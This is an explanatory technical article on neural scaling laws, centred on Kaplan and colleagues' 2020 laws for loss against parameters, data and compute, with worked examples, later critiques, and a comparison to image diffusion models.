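# Scaling laws in language models and in image diffusion models

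## What a scaling law measures

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a trained neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. The best-known laws concern language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many such models and found that the error fell along smooth curves as the models grew. The curves were regular enough that researchers could use small training runs to forecast the results of large ones.

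Even if small training runs forecast large ones for text, they may not do so for image generators, many of which are diffusion models that learn a different task from a different kind of data. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Luma AI, describes scaling analysis as a standard industrial tool for language models that remains largely unexplored for image generation. Comparing the two fields requires a few quantities that mean nearly the same thing in both.

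### Loss, parameters and tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averaged about 1.4 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. N stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens used in training.

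The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For language models it is the cross-entropy: take the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, take the negative of its natural logarithm, and average over many tokens of text that the model did not train on. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat":

- The model gives "mat" a probability of 0.50: loss = −ln 0.50 = 0.69 nats.
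- The model gives "mat" a probability of 0.05: loss = −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats.

The nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss is zero if the model is certain of the right token, and ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats, if it spreads its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary.

Some authors prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, the same as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent and proposes using perplexity to compare different developers' models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict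 raw text. But loss does not account for the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards and teaches a model to write code or solve science problems, so a scaling law for loss does not by itself show how useful the finished model will be.

### Counting compute

Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For a transformer, the kind of network most language models use, a short formula approximates C well.

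Nearly all the work consists of multiplying the numbers that represent a token by the network's parameters and adding up the products. Each parameter therefore costs one multiplication and one addition per token, so it takes about 2N operations to carry one token forward through the network and get a prediction. Training then has to find out how each parameter should change, which it does by passing the error backward, layer by layer. At every layer the backward pass involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward one: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs (the layer below needs this to do its own share). That adds about 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, and for D tokens:

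C ≈ 6ND

A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens thus takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Kaplan and colleagues give compute in PF-days. One PF-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, so this run would take about 1.4 PF-days.

D in this formula counts every token processed, so a second pass over the same text counts again. Kaplan and colleagues leave the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into numbers, out of N. Some later studies include them, which shifts the fitted laws. The formula also omits some of the computation in attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to the others. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, the omitted part is about 5% of the rest for a network that represents each token by 1,600 numbers and reads 1,024 tokens at a time. It grows with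 the length of the sequence, and images can make very long sequences.

### How an image diffusion model works

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, developers first compress each image with a separate network and arrange the result as a grid of small patches, which serve as the tokens. In Chickering and colleagues' models, a 512-by-512-pixel image becomes a 32-by-32 grid, or 1,024 tokens. They then mix the compressed image x with random noise ε to get (1 − t)x + tε, where the proportion t varies between examples. The network receives this mixture, the value of t and usually a caption, and must predict the direction from the image to the noise, ε − x. Its loss is the average squared difference between the predicted direction and the true one. This loss has different units from cross-entropy and its own floor. To generate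 an image, the program starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction backward in small steps (50 in *Abra*), and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

When the network is a transformer, N, D and C carry over with small changes. D counts image tokens, and N usually leaves out the separate network that reads the caption. The approximation C ≈ 6ND is less reliable for large images because it omits part of the compute used by attention. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels can contain roughly 65,000 tokens. At that length, in the 1,600-wide network above, the omitted compute would be more than three times as large as everything 6ND includes.

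### Power laws and small exponents

A quantity follows a power law when multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. The simplest version for loss is

L = (X_c / X)^α

where X can be parameters, data or compute. The exponent α sets how steeply the loss falls. The constant X_c sets the height of the curve, and is the value of X at which the formula gives a loss of exactly 1. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, the law is a straight line with slope −α. Kaplan and colleagues point out that X_c changes with the way one cuts text into tokens and so has no fundamental meaning. Such a change rescales every loss by roughly the same factor, which moves the line up or down and leaves its slope alone. This is why the literature argues about exponents and seldom about constants.

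Halving the loss requires multiplying X by 2^(1/α), which is four when α = 0.5. Language models improve far more slowly, with exponents between 0.05 and 0.1 in Kaplan and colleagues' main laws. In that range, even small differences between exponents greatly change how much X must increase to halve the loss.

| Exponent α | Doubling X multiplies the loss by | Increase in X for a 10% lower loss | Increase in X for half the loss |
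|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.23-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 2.9-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 8.2-fold | about 1 million-fold |

The increases also compound. At α = 0.05, reducing the loss by 10% takes about 8 times the compute, and reducing it by another 10% multiplies the compute by about 8 again, to roughly 68 times the original amount. It is less clear whether a 10% reduction is a modest gain in practice. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth decline in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

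### The floor under the loss

A pure power law heads toward zero as X grows, and the loss on real text cannot. Consider a model that predicts tosses of a fair coin. The best it can do is give heads and tails a probability of one half each, so its loss never drops below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large it is. Text is partly like this, since most sentences could continue in several ways. The loss that would remain even for a perfect model is the irreducible loss, and for cross-entropy it equals the entropy of the data. Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws and saw no sign of levelling off, but they accepted that their lines had to bend eventually for this reason. The second common form builds the floor in:

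L = E + A / X^α

Here E is the irreducible loss, and only the remainder, A / X^α, follows a power law.

The floor, E, depends on the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on ordinary web text and on artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before it. Their rough estimates of E were 3.18 nats for the web text and 5.40 for the artificial text, which gives a model much less information for predicting the next token.

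Leaving E out distorts both the fitted exponent and the forecast at large X. To illustrate this, the invented losses below follow the formula L = 2 + 4 / X^0.5, so the true exponent is 0.5 and the true floor is 2.

| X | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Loss above the floor | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each fourfold increase in X halves the loss above the floor. Fitting a pure power law to the second row, by drawing the best straight line through the four points on logarithmic axes, gives an exponent of 0.21, less than half the true value. The line passes within 6% of every point, but at X = 1,024 it gives a loss of 1.32, which is impossible because it is below the floor. The formula behind the data gives 2.125. The curvature could have revealed the problem, because the exponent calculated from neighbouring points drops from 0.29 to 0.21 to 0.13.

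The same thing happens with real models. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted loss against model size, with and without E, for six models from Pythia, a family of openly published language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. The two fits gave exponents that differed by a factor of nearly two, and the fit without E had almost ten times the squared error. They conclude that a correct scaling curve should bend on logarithmic axes, and that the straight lines in much of the literature understate how fast the reducible loss falls.

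The floor E is hard to estimate because it lies beyond the range of any experiment. According to *Skaling* (2026), the data constrain E only weakly, and any error in E shifts the other coefficients to compensate. One remedy in that paper is to fit the differences in loss between pairs of runs, since subtracting one loss from another cancels a constant floor. In the invented data, the successive differences are 2, 1 and 0.5. They halve with each fourfold increase, which gives an exponent of 0.5 without any estimate of E. Real measurements are noisier than these. In any comparison, including one between text and images, an exponent from a pure power law is not comparable with one from a fit with a floor.

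### The forerunner of 2017

Researchers had found power laws in deep learning before Kaplan and colleagues' work. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017) looked for them in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time. They divided each training set into subsets, each roughly twice the size of the last, searched for the model that did best on each subset, and plotted its error against the amount of data.

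The error followed a power law in all four fields. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but nearly all the measured ones were much smaller: about 0.07 for models that predict words, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech and 0.31 for naming the object in a picture. Changing the network's design moved the curve up or down but barely changed its slope. For example, two quite different kinds of word-predicting network had practically the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues reported that they had not yet found anything that changed the exponent within a task.

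They also described where a power law should stop. With very little data a model can only guess, and their image classifiers did no better than chance below about 25 pictures per category. With enough data the error should flatten out at an irreducible level, which they reached only on toy problems. When they held the size of a translation model fixed and gave it more data, the error followed a power law plus a constant, and the constant reflected the limits of that particular model. A fitted E can therefore include error from having too few parameters as well as from the unpredictability of the data, depending on what the experimenters held fixed.

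The image results are only somewhat encouraging for the question about generators, because naming the object in a picture is a much narrower task than producing the picture, and the networks had little in common with diffusion transformers. Language had the smallest exponents of the four fields, and Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate.

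## Loss against model size, data and compute in Kaplan et al. 2020

Hestness and colleagues had mostly measured error against the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured loss against data, model size and compute, over much wider ranges.

Kaplan et al. took their text from WebText2, a collection of web pages linked in Reddit posts. Each post needed a score of at least 3 from other users, a rough sign that people found the page worth reading. The collection contained 20.3 million documents, or 22.9 billion tokens, and they set aside 660 million of the tokens for testing.

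The models were transformers ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings. The parameter count is N ≈ 12 × layers × width², where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. A model with one layer and a width of 8 has 768 parameters, and one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion. A standard run updated the parameters 250,000 times, each time after a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or about six passes over the training text.

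### The three laws

Each law describes what happens when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful.

| Scarce resource | Law for the loss | Conditions | Effect of doubling | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Ample data, training close to convergence | 5% lower loss | 16% lower loss |
| Dataset size, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | A large model, stopped early | 6% lower loss | 20% lower loss |
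| Compute, C_min, in PF-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C_min)^0.050 | The best model size, ample data, small batches | 3% lower loss | 11% lower loss |

For the first law, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on all of the training text until further training barely helped. The formula gives a loss of 4.02 nats for a model with 1 million parameters and 2.38 nats for one with 1 billion, or perplexities of about 55 and 11. Every doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, so the gain in nats shrinks as the model grows. Going from 1 million to 2 million parameters lowers the loss by 0.21 nats. Going from 1 billion to 2 billion lowers it by only 0.12 and takes a thousand times as many extra parameters.

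The second law comes from training a single network, with 36 layers, a width of 1,280 and about 708 million parameters, on subsets of WebText2 of different sizes. A network that trains repeatedly on a small text starts to memorize it, and its loss on new text falls for a while and then rises, which is called overfitting. Kaplan and colleagues stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. In this law, D is the size of the subset, not counting repeated passes.

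To find the compute law, Kaplan et al. searched all their training runs for the model with the lowest loss after using each amount of compute. A power law with an exponent of 0.057 fitted the results. However, almost all the runs used the same batch size, about 524,000 tokens, which wasted more compute in some runs than in others. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the parameters should change, but beyond a critical size the improvement is slight and most of the extra computation is wasted. The critical size rises as the loss falls, from roughly 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 nats to 1.1 million at 3 nats by their fit.

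C_min corrects for this waste. It is an estimate of the compute that a run would have needed with very small batches:

C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit)

Here B is the batch size used and B_crit is the critical batch size. The correction divides the compute by about 2.9 at a loss of 4 nats and by 1.5 at 3 nats. On a graph of loss against compute, this moves weaker models further left than stronger ones, which flattens the line and lowers the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. Kaplan and colleagues expected the corrected law to extrapolate more reliably, but they calculated it from runs at the ordinary batch size rather than retraining the models with small batches.

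The corrected law gives a loss of 2.66 nats at 1 PF-day, 2.37 at 10 and 2.11 at 100, corresponding to perplexities of about 14, 11 and 8. Compute has the smallest exponent of the three because it must be divided between a larger model and more training. Kaplan and colleagues worked out the best division separately.

### Leaving out the embeddings

The results for model size fall on a single line only if N excludes the embedding parameters. The embedding tables have a row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and each of the 1,024 positions, so they grow with the network's width but not its depth. At a width of 8, they contain about 410,000 parameters, compared with 768 in the rest of a one-layer network. In the 48-layer network, they contain 82 million, compared with 1.5 billion in the rest.

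When Kaplan and colleagues included embedding parameters in the model size, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on the total parameter count. When they excluded those parameters, models of different depths converged on a single trend, and the only clear exceptions were networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions. They inferred that developers could make the embedding table smaller without harming performance.

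This N gives a clean line, but for small models it is far below the real parameter count. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists a three-layer model with 5.2 million parameters, of which only 0.33 million count toward Kaplan and colleagues' N. For a model with 902 million parameters, N is 826 million, a difference of about 8%. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, recommend counting all the parameters. They attribute much of a later dispute over how to divide compute between model size and data to Kaplan and colleagues leaving some parameters out while relying on small models.

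### Shape matters little

Kaplan and colleagues found that varying a network's shape at a fixed N changed the loss by only a few percent. N grows with the number of layers and with the square of the width, so a network with four times as many layers must be half as wide to keep the same N. The aspect ratio, which is the width divided by the number of layers, could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

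A model's shape affects the loss so little that a single number, N, can stand for its size. But the exponents are so small that, by the compute law, lowering the loss by even 3% takes about 1.8 times the compute, so a developer with a large budget would care about shape even though its effect hardly shows on the graph.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to deep networks, as Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Don't be lazy*. Under the standard rules for setting up a network, the best learning rate (how far the parameters move at each update) changes with depth, so a deep network that takes its settings from a shallow one trains badly. Dey and colleagues adjusted the settings for depth and repeated the test at three sizes up to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. At the largest size, a network with 179 layers reached a loss of 2.330 nats, 1.9% higher than the 2.286 nats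 of the best-shaped network, which had 32 layers. The gap was 3.6% under an earlier rule that adjusts only for width, so better tuning made shape matter even less.

Researchers agree less about which shape is best. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, call the earlier literature on shape extensive but somewhat inconclusive. They trained 22 models with between 3 and 80 layers and found that deeper ones reached a lower loss for the same number of FLOPs. But the deeper models took much longer to train with common open-source software, which favours wider ones when time is limited.

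Kaplan and colleagues suggested that depth may have a weak effect because a deep transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallower networks that pool their predictions. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) gives this idea some support. It reports that many layers of large language models have similar functions and probably reduce the error by averaging. It also reports that loss scales inversely with depth, so extra layers do help. Kaplan and colleagues found only that, at a fixed N, extra width helps about as much.

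### Older kinds of network

Architecture matters more than shape. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one token at a time, on the same data and with the same context length as their transformers. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers with the same N, but did worse on later ones. A transformer can use any earlier token directly, while an LSTM has to store information about earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size.

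A transformer's predictions improve as it gets further into a passage. At a fixed model size, the loss fell roughly as a power law in a token's position within the 1,024-token passage. But even modestly sized models trained on 8-token passages beat the largest models trained on 1,024-token passages on the very first tokens, since the short-passage models could devote all their capacity to those tokens.

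The disadvantage of LSTMs seems to grow with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs with transformers at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so their scaling exponents differ. This is an exception to the finding by Hestness and colleagues that a network's design shifts the loss curve without changing its slope. Smaller changes did fit that finding, as the slope hardly changed when Gundlach and colleagues undid four common improvements made to the transformer since 2017.

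The result also can't be generalized to every network with a running memory. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a redesigned LSTM in 380 training runs and a transformer in 292, at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The redesigned LSTM had lower loss than the transformer for the same compute, over almost five orders of magnitude of compute. This is partly because it uses less compute on long passages, so the same compute can train a larger network. Its advantage therefore depends on the measure used to compare the networks. Kaplan and colleagues compared them by N, which doesn't account for this difference in compute.

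### Loss on other text

To check whether the scaling law held beyond WebText2, which consists of web pages popular on Reddit, Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl (a broad scrape of the web), without training them on any of these. The loss was higher than on WebText2, but it fell as a power law in N with nearly the same exponent. The gap between the two losses grew only very slowly with model size.

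The gap between a model's loss on WebText2 and its loss on other texts did not depend on the model's depth or stage of training. If a large model partway through training and a smaller, fully trained one had the same loss on WebText2, they also had about the same loss on the other texts. Loss on WebText2 could therefore be used to estimate loss on the others.

Later evidence supports the regularity but replaces the constant gap with something more general. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses on different texts and tasks across more than 6,000 saved stages of training. The losses followed a shifted power law:

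L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are a model's losses on two datasets, E_x and E_y are the corresponding irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. The gap is constant in the special case where K and κ both equal 1. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while changing the tokenizer or architecture had much less effect and changing the model's size had almost none. The gap that Kaplan and colleagues measured is therefore best read as a property of models trained on WebText2, and another training set could produce a different gap.

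All these tests used only text. Kaplan and colleagues did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language, and they suggested testing the laws on images, audio and video.

### How far each law reaches

Two runs that differed only in their random starting point could end 0.02 to 0.05 nats apart. Doubling a model of 1 billion parameters lowers the loss by only 0.12 nats, so determining an exponent requires a wide range of sizes. Kaplan and colleagues reported ranges of eight orders of magnitude in compute (C_min), six in model size (N) and more than two in dataset size (D). They also tried other curves, such as logarithms, and found that power laws fitted much better.

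The six orders of magnitude for N span all the models, from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues left one-layer networks out of the fits for size and compute because the step from one layer to two makes a visible lump in the compute data. The models they describe training close to convergence start at two layers and a width of 128, or about 390,000 parameters, which is about three and a half orders of magnitude below the largest. They report that adding the excluded models barely changes the fit and that the line extrapolates well in both directions.

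The law for data has the weakest support. WebText2 had 22 billion tokens, but data would have been the main limit on the 708-million-parameter model only up to about 4.5 billion. At that point the data law predicts a loss of 2.44 nats, the lowest that the model-size law allows for a model of this size on any amount of text. The smallest subset had about 22 million tokens, which the model got through in about 40 updates. It overfitted very early there, and a combined formula for N and D fitted these runs poorly. Data would therefore have been the main limit over only about 2.3 orders of magnitude.

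The slope is also less certain. The data exponent is 0.103 in the combined formula, instead of 0.095 in the simple law. Halving the loss would then take about 840 times as much data, rather than nearly 1,500 times as much.

The data law is also weak because every point in it comes from a model of the same size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on between 100 million and 400 million distinct tokens. Having less text hurt larger models more, so Kaplan and colleagues might well have found a different slope with a smaller or larger model.

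Kaplan et al. also did little to fight overfitting. They used one fixed setting of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and warned that better methods could alter their results. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how much better methods can help. On 200 million tokens of web text, the usual recipe reached a loss of 3.75 nats at best. With a penalty on large parameters up to 30 times stronger than usual, they estimate that a very large model would reach 3.43 nats, for which the usual recipe would need 2.29 times as much text. The exponent in the data law stayed between 0.23 and 0.24 for the usual recipe, the improved one and a third that combined several models. So the training method probably has a large effect on the constant in the data law and a much smaller one on the exponent.

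Most of the difference between these exponents and 0.095 can come from the floor. Kim and colleagues included a floor of about 1.9 nats, while all three 2020 laws are pure power laws with no floor. At a loss L, a curve with exponent α and floor E has a local slope of α(L − E)/L on logarithmic axes. With Kim and colleagues' values, the slope is about 0.12 at a loss of 3.75 nats and 0.09 at 3 nats, so Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095 falls between them. The two studies used different text, so the match is only approximate.

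Kaplan and colleagues expected their lines to level off eventually, and later fits suggest how far away that point was. Pearce and Song give two estimates of the floor on loss, 1.69 and 1.82 nats, both from the data of DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. The law for N would pass below those values at about 90 billion and 30 billion parameters respectively, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different text and tokens. The real curve has to bend before reaching those sizes, and Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had about a twentieth of the smaller number of parameters.

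## How Kaplan et al. combined the laws and divided a compute budget

Each of the three laws above assumes that only one resource is scarce. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose model size, the amount of text and training time together. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fitted one formula for model size and the amount of text, and another for model size and training time. The second formula led to their best-known advice, to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model.

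### Model size and data together

For a model with N parameters that trains on D distinct tokens and stops when its test loss stops falling, the formula is

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

In the best fit, α_N was 0.076, α_D was 0.103, N_c was 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c was 1.8 × 10¹³. The term with N is large when the model is small, and the term with D is large when there is little text. For a billion parameters and 22 billion tokens, the two terms are about 3,520 and 820. Raising their sum to the power 0.103 gives a loss of 2.37 nats. With unlimited text, the term with D is zero and the loss is 2.32 nats.

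Kaplan and colleagues chose this form on three principles. First, changing how text is split into tokens should change only N_c and D_c, as in the single-factor laws. Second, the formula should reduce to the law for N alone when text is unlimited, and to the law for D alone when model size is unlimited. Third, when D is very large, the extra loss from limited text should shrink in proportion to 1/D, with smaller corrections in 1/D², 1/D³ and so on.

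Kaplan et al. call the 1/D principle more speculative than the others. They reason that a model overfits because its training text is a random sample, and the variance of an average over a sample falls as 1/D. This assumes that sampling noise outweighs other sources of error, such as small batches, and they wrote that they would not trust the argument much without evidence. The principle is also why the formula treats N and D differently. A symmetrical version would need a fifth constant and could not be expanded in whole powers of 1/D. They consider the formula's good fit to the data its main justification.

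Because N and D sit inside the same power, extra text helps a large model more than a small one. The main alternative, an additive law, gives N and D separate terms, so extra text lowers every model's loss by the same number of nats. *Skaling* combined the 2020 law's coupling of N and D with the additive law's exponents and used low-compute runs to predict 112 high-compute ones. The average error was 0.60%, 3.9 times smaller than the additive law's, so the coupling seems worth keeping.

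Other features of the formula have held up less well. Like the single-factor laws, it has no floor on the loss, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that its predicted loss also goes to infinity as N or D approaches zero. A model that has learned nothing can still guess at random and get a loss of about 10.8 nats. Fitting the formula also requires runs in which N and D vary separately. According to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), if D were always the same multiple of N and the two exponents were equal, no fit could determine N_c and D_c separately. Kaplan and colleagues varied N and D separately, so this problem affects people who reuse their formula more than their own fit.

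### How much text prevents overfitting

Dividing L(N, D) by the loss with unlimited text shows how much a shortage of text costs:

L(N, D) / L(N, ∞) = [1 + (N / N_c)^(α_N/α_D) × D_c / D]^α_D

The right-hand side depends on N and D only through the ratio N^0.74 / D, since 0.076 / 0.103 is about 0.74, so D must grow as N^0.74 to keep the penalty constant. A model with 8 times the parameters needs about 4.7 times the text (8^0.74), which Kaplan and colleagues round to 5.

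They also estimated how much text makes the penalty too small to notice. Random differences between runs changed the loss by roughly 0.02, and keeping overfitting below that level requires

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

To keep overfitting from raising its loss by more than 2%, or about 0.05 nats, a model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens (5,000 × N^0.74, where N^0.74 is about 4.6 million). That is about as many tokens as WebText2 contains. A model with 1.5 billion parameters would need about 31 billion, and Kaplan et al. expected mild overfitting in their largest models.

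The constant of 5,000 probably depends on how the model is trained. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising the penalty on large parameters to ten times its standard strength reduced a fitted overfitting coefficient by about 70%. That coefficient belongs to a different formula, so it does not convert directly into a new constant, but the reduction suggests that a better training recipe would need less text. The rule applies to models trained close to convergence, which Kaplan and colleagues warned is usually not the most efficient way to use compute.

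### The critical batch size

Training time is harder to handle than data because the progress a model makes in one update depends on the batch size. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) had traced the critical batch size to noise in the gradient, the direction and amount by which the parameters should change. Each batch gives only an estimate of the gradient, and at roughly the critical size, the noise in that estimate is as large as the gradient itself. Well below that size, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates needed.

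They found that the number of updates S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss follow a simple trade-off:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest possible number of updates, which requires very large batches, and E_min is the smallest possible number of examples, which requires very small ones. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min / S_min. Training at that size takes 2 S_min updates and 2 E_min examples.

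This equation gives the correction from C to C_min in the compute law. Since E is the batch size B times S, multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives E / E_min = 1 + B / B_crit. Compute is proportional to the number of examples, so C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit). The same steps give S_min = S / (1 + B_crit / B). At a loss of 3 nats, for example, 100,000 updates at Kaplan and colleagues' usual batch size correspond to about 33,000 updates with very large batches.

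Kaplan and colleagues measured B_crit for two sizes of transformer and found that it depended on the loss alone:

B_crit = B_* / L^(1/α_B), with B_* ≈ 2 × 10⁸ tokens and α_B ≈ 0.21

The critical batch size roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. Because it depends on the target loss, Kaplan et al. did not train every model at its critical batch size.

Later measurements found that B_crit depends on the amount of training data, not on loss alone. If it depended only on loss, a larger model trained on the same amount of text would have a larger critical batch size, because it reaches a lower loss. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. When they kept the amount of text fixed, the critical batch size grew only as N^0.087. When they increased text in proportion to model size,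 it grew as N^0.47. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) also found that it grows with the amount of data, roughly as D^0.5, regardless of model size.

The trade-off equation is better supported, although it implies that training uses the least compute with a batch of one example. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, notes that this conflicts with practice, where the best batch size grows with the amount of text. But Bergsma and colleagues found that the equation fitted their runs decently except at very small batch sizes, and that small batches differed little in loss once they had tuned the penalty on large parameters. C_min is therefore slightly idealized, but probably not misleading within the range of the experiments.

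*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) criticizes a shortcut that estimates B_crit from gradient noise. On models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the shortcut gave values several orders of magnitude too low. Kaplan and colleagues checked the noise but used direct measurements of B_crit in their later analysis, so this criticism does not undermine the 2020 fit.

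### The law for training time

With S_min as a standard measure of training time, one formula described the learning curves of models of all sizes:

L(N, S_min) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (S_c / S_min)^α_S

The fit gave α_N = 0.077, N_c = 6.5 × 10¹³, α_S = 0.76 and S_c = 2,100. The term with N is the loss that the model would reach if it trained forever on unlimited text. The term with S_min is the part of the loss that more training would remove. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a loss of 2.65 nats after 10,000 updates and 2.40 after 100,000, and the term with N accounts for 2.35 of each.

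Since the term for training time is the same for every model, the early part of a learning curve gives a rough forecast of the rest. The fit was poor at the very start of training, and Kaplan and colleagues called it imperfect but compelling for such a simple equation.

They also used the formula to estimate when to stop training a model on limited text. Its learning curve should match the curve for unlimited text until overfitting begins, so training should continue at least until the formula's term for incomplete training has shrunk to the size of the overfitting penalty. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens, that penalty is 0.05 nats, and the earliest sensible stopping point is about 107,000 updates at very large batch sizes. The true point is later because the test loss falls more slowly when text is limited.

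### Dividing the budget

With compute fixed, a larger model can be trained for fewer updates. As model size N grows, the loss term with N falls and the term with the number of updates S rises, so the loss is lowest at an intermediate N. Kaplan and colleagues found this size by setting compute C = 6NBS, with batch size B at its critical value, and minimizing the loss over N.

At the minimum, a slight change in N leaves the loss unchanged. This also means that B_crit, which depends only on the loss, stays put. Increasing N by 1% then lowers the model-size term by about 0.077% of itself. It also reduces the number of updates by 1%, which raises the training term by about 0.76% of itself. These changes cancel when

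α_N × (N_c / N)^α_N = α_S × (S_c / S)^α_S

The training term must therefore be α_N / α_S, or about 10%, of the model-size term. So the most efficient run stops when its loss is still about 10% above the loss the same model could eventually reach.

The exponents follow from this fixed ratio. Since both terms remain constant fractions of the loss, N must grow as L^(−1/α_N) and S as L^(−1/α_S) as the loss falls. The critical batch size grows as L^(−1/α_B). Multiplying the three together gives the growth of compute, and turning that around gives L ∝ C^(−α_C), where

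α_C = 1 / (1/α_S + 1/α_B + 1/α_N)

= 1 / (1/0.76 + 1/0.21 + 1/0.077)

= 1 / (1.32 + 4.76 + 12.99) = 0.052

The exponent fitted directly to the compute data was 0.050. The sum also shows how to divide extra compute, because each number's share of the total is the exponent with which that resource should grow. Model size accounts for 12.99 of the 19.07, so N should grow as C^0.68. Its share is the largest because its loss exponent is the smallest, which means N must grow much more than the other two resources to lower the loss by the same factor.

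| Quantity | Exponent from the formula | Exponent reported from the fits | Effect of ten times the compute, using the reported exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, N | 0.68 | 0.73 | 5.4 times |
| Batch size, B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.7 times |
| Number of updates, S | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.07 times |
| Tokens processed, B × S | 0.32 | 0.27 | 1.9 times |

The main text of the 2020 paper gives α_C as 0.054 and the predicted exponent for N as 0.71, which is closer to 0.73. Its appendix gives α_C as 0.052, which is more consistent with the published exponents. Using 0.73 instead of 0.68 doubles the recommended model size for a millionfold increase in compute. The agreement between the predicted and fitted exponents is not an independent check on the advice, because both come from the same family of training runs and a flaw in how those runs were set up could affect both.

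### The advice that followed

With ten times the compute, then, a developer should make the model about five times larger, process about twice as much text, and stop training well before the loss levels off. Most of the extra text should go into larger batches, so training would need hardly any more updates. Kaplan and colleagues thought their results might be consistent with no increase at all.

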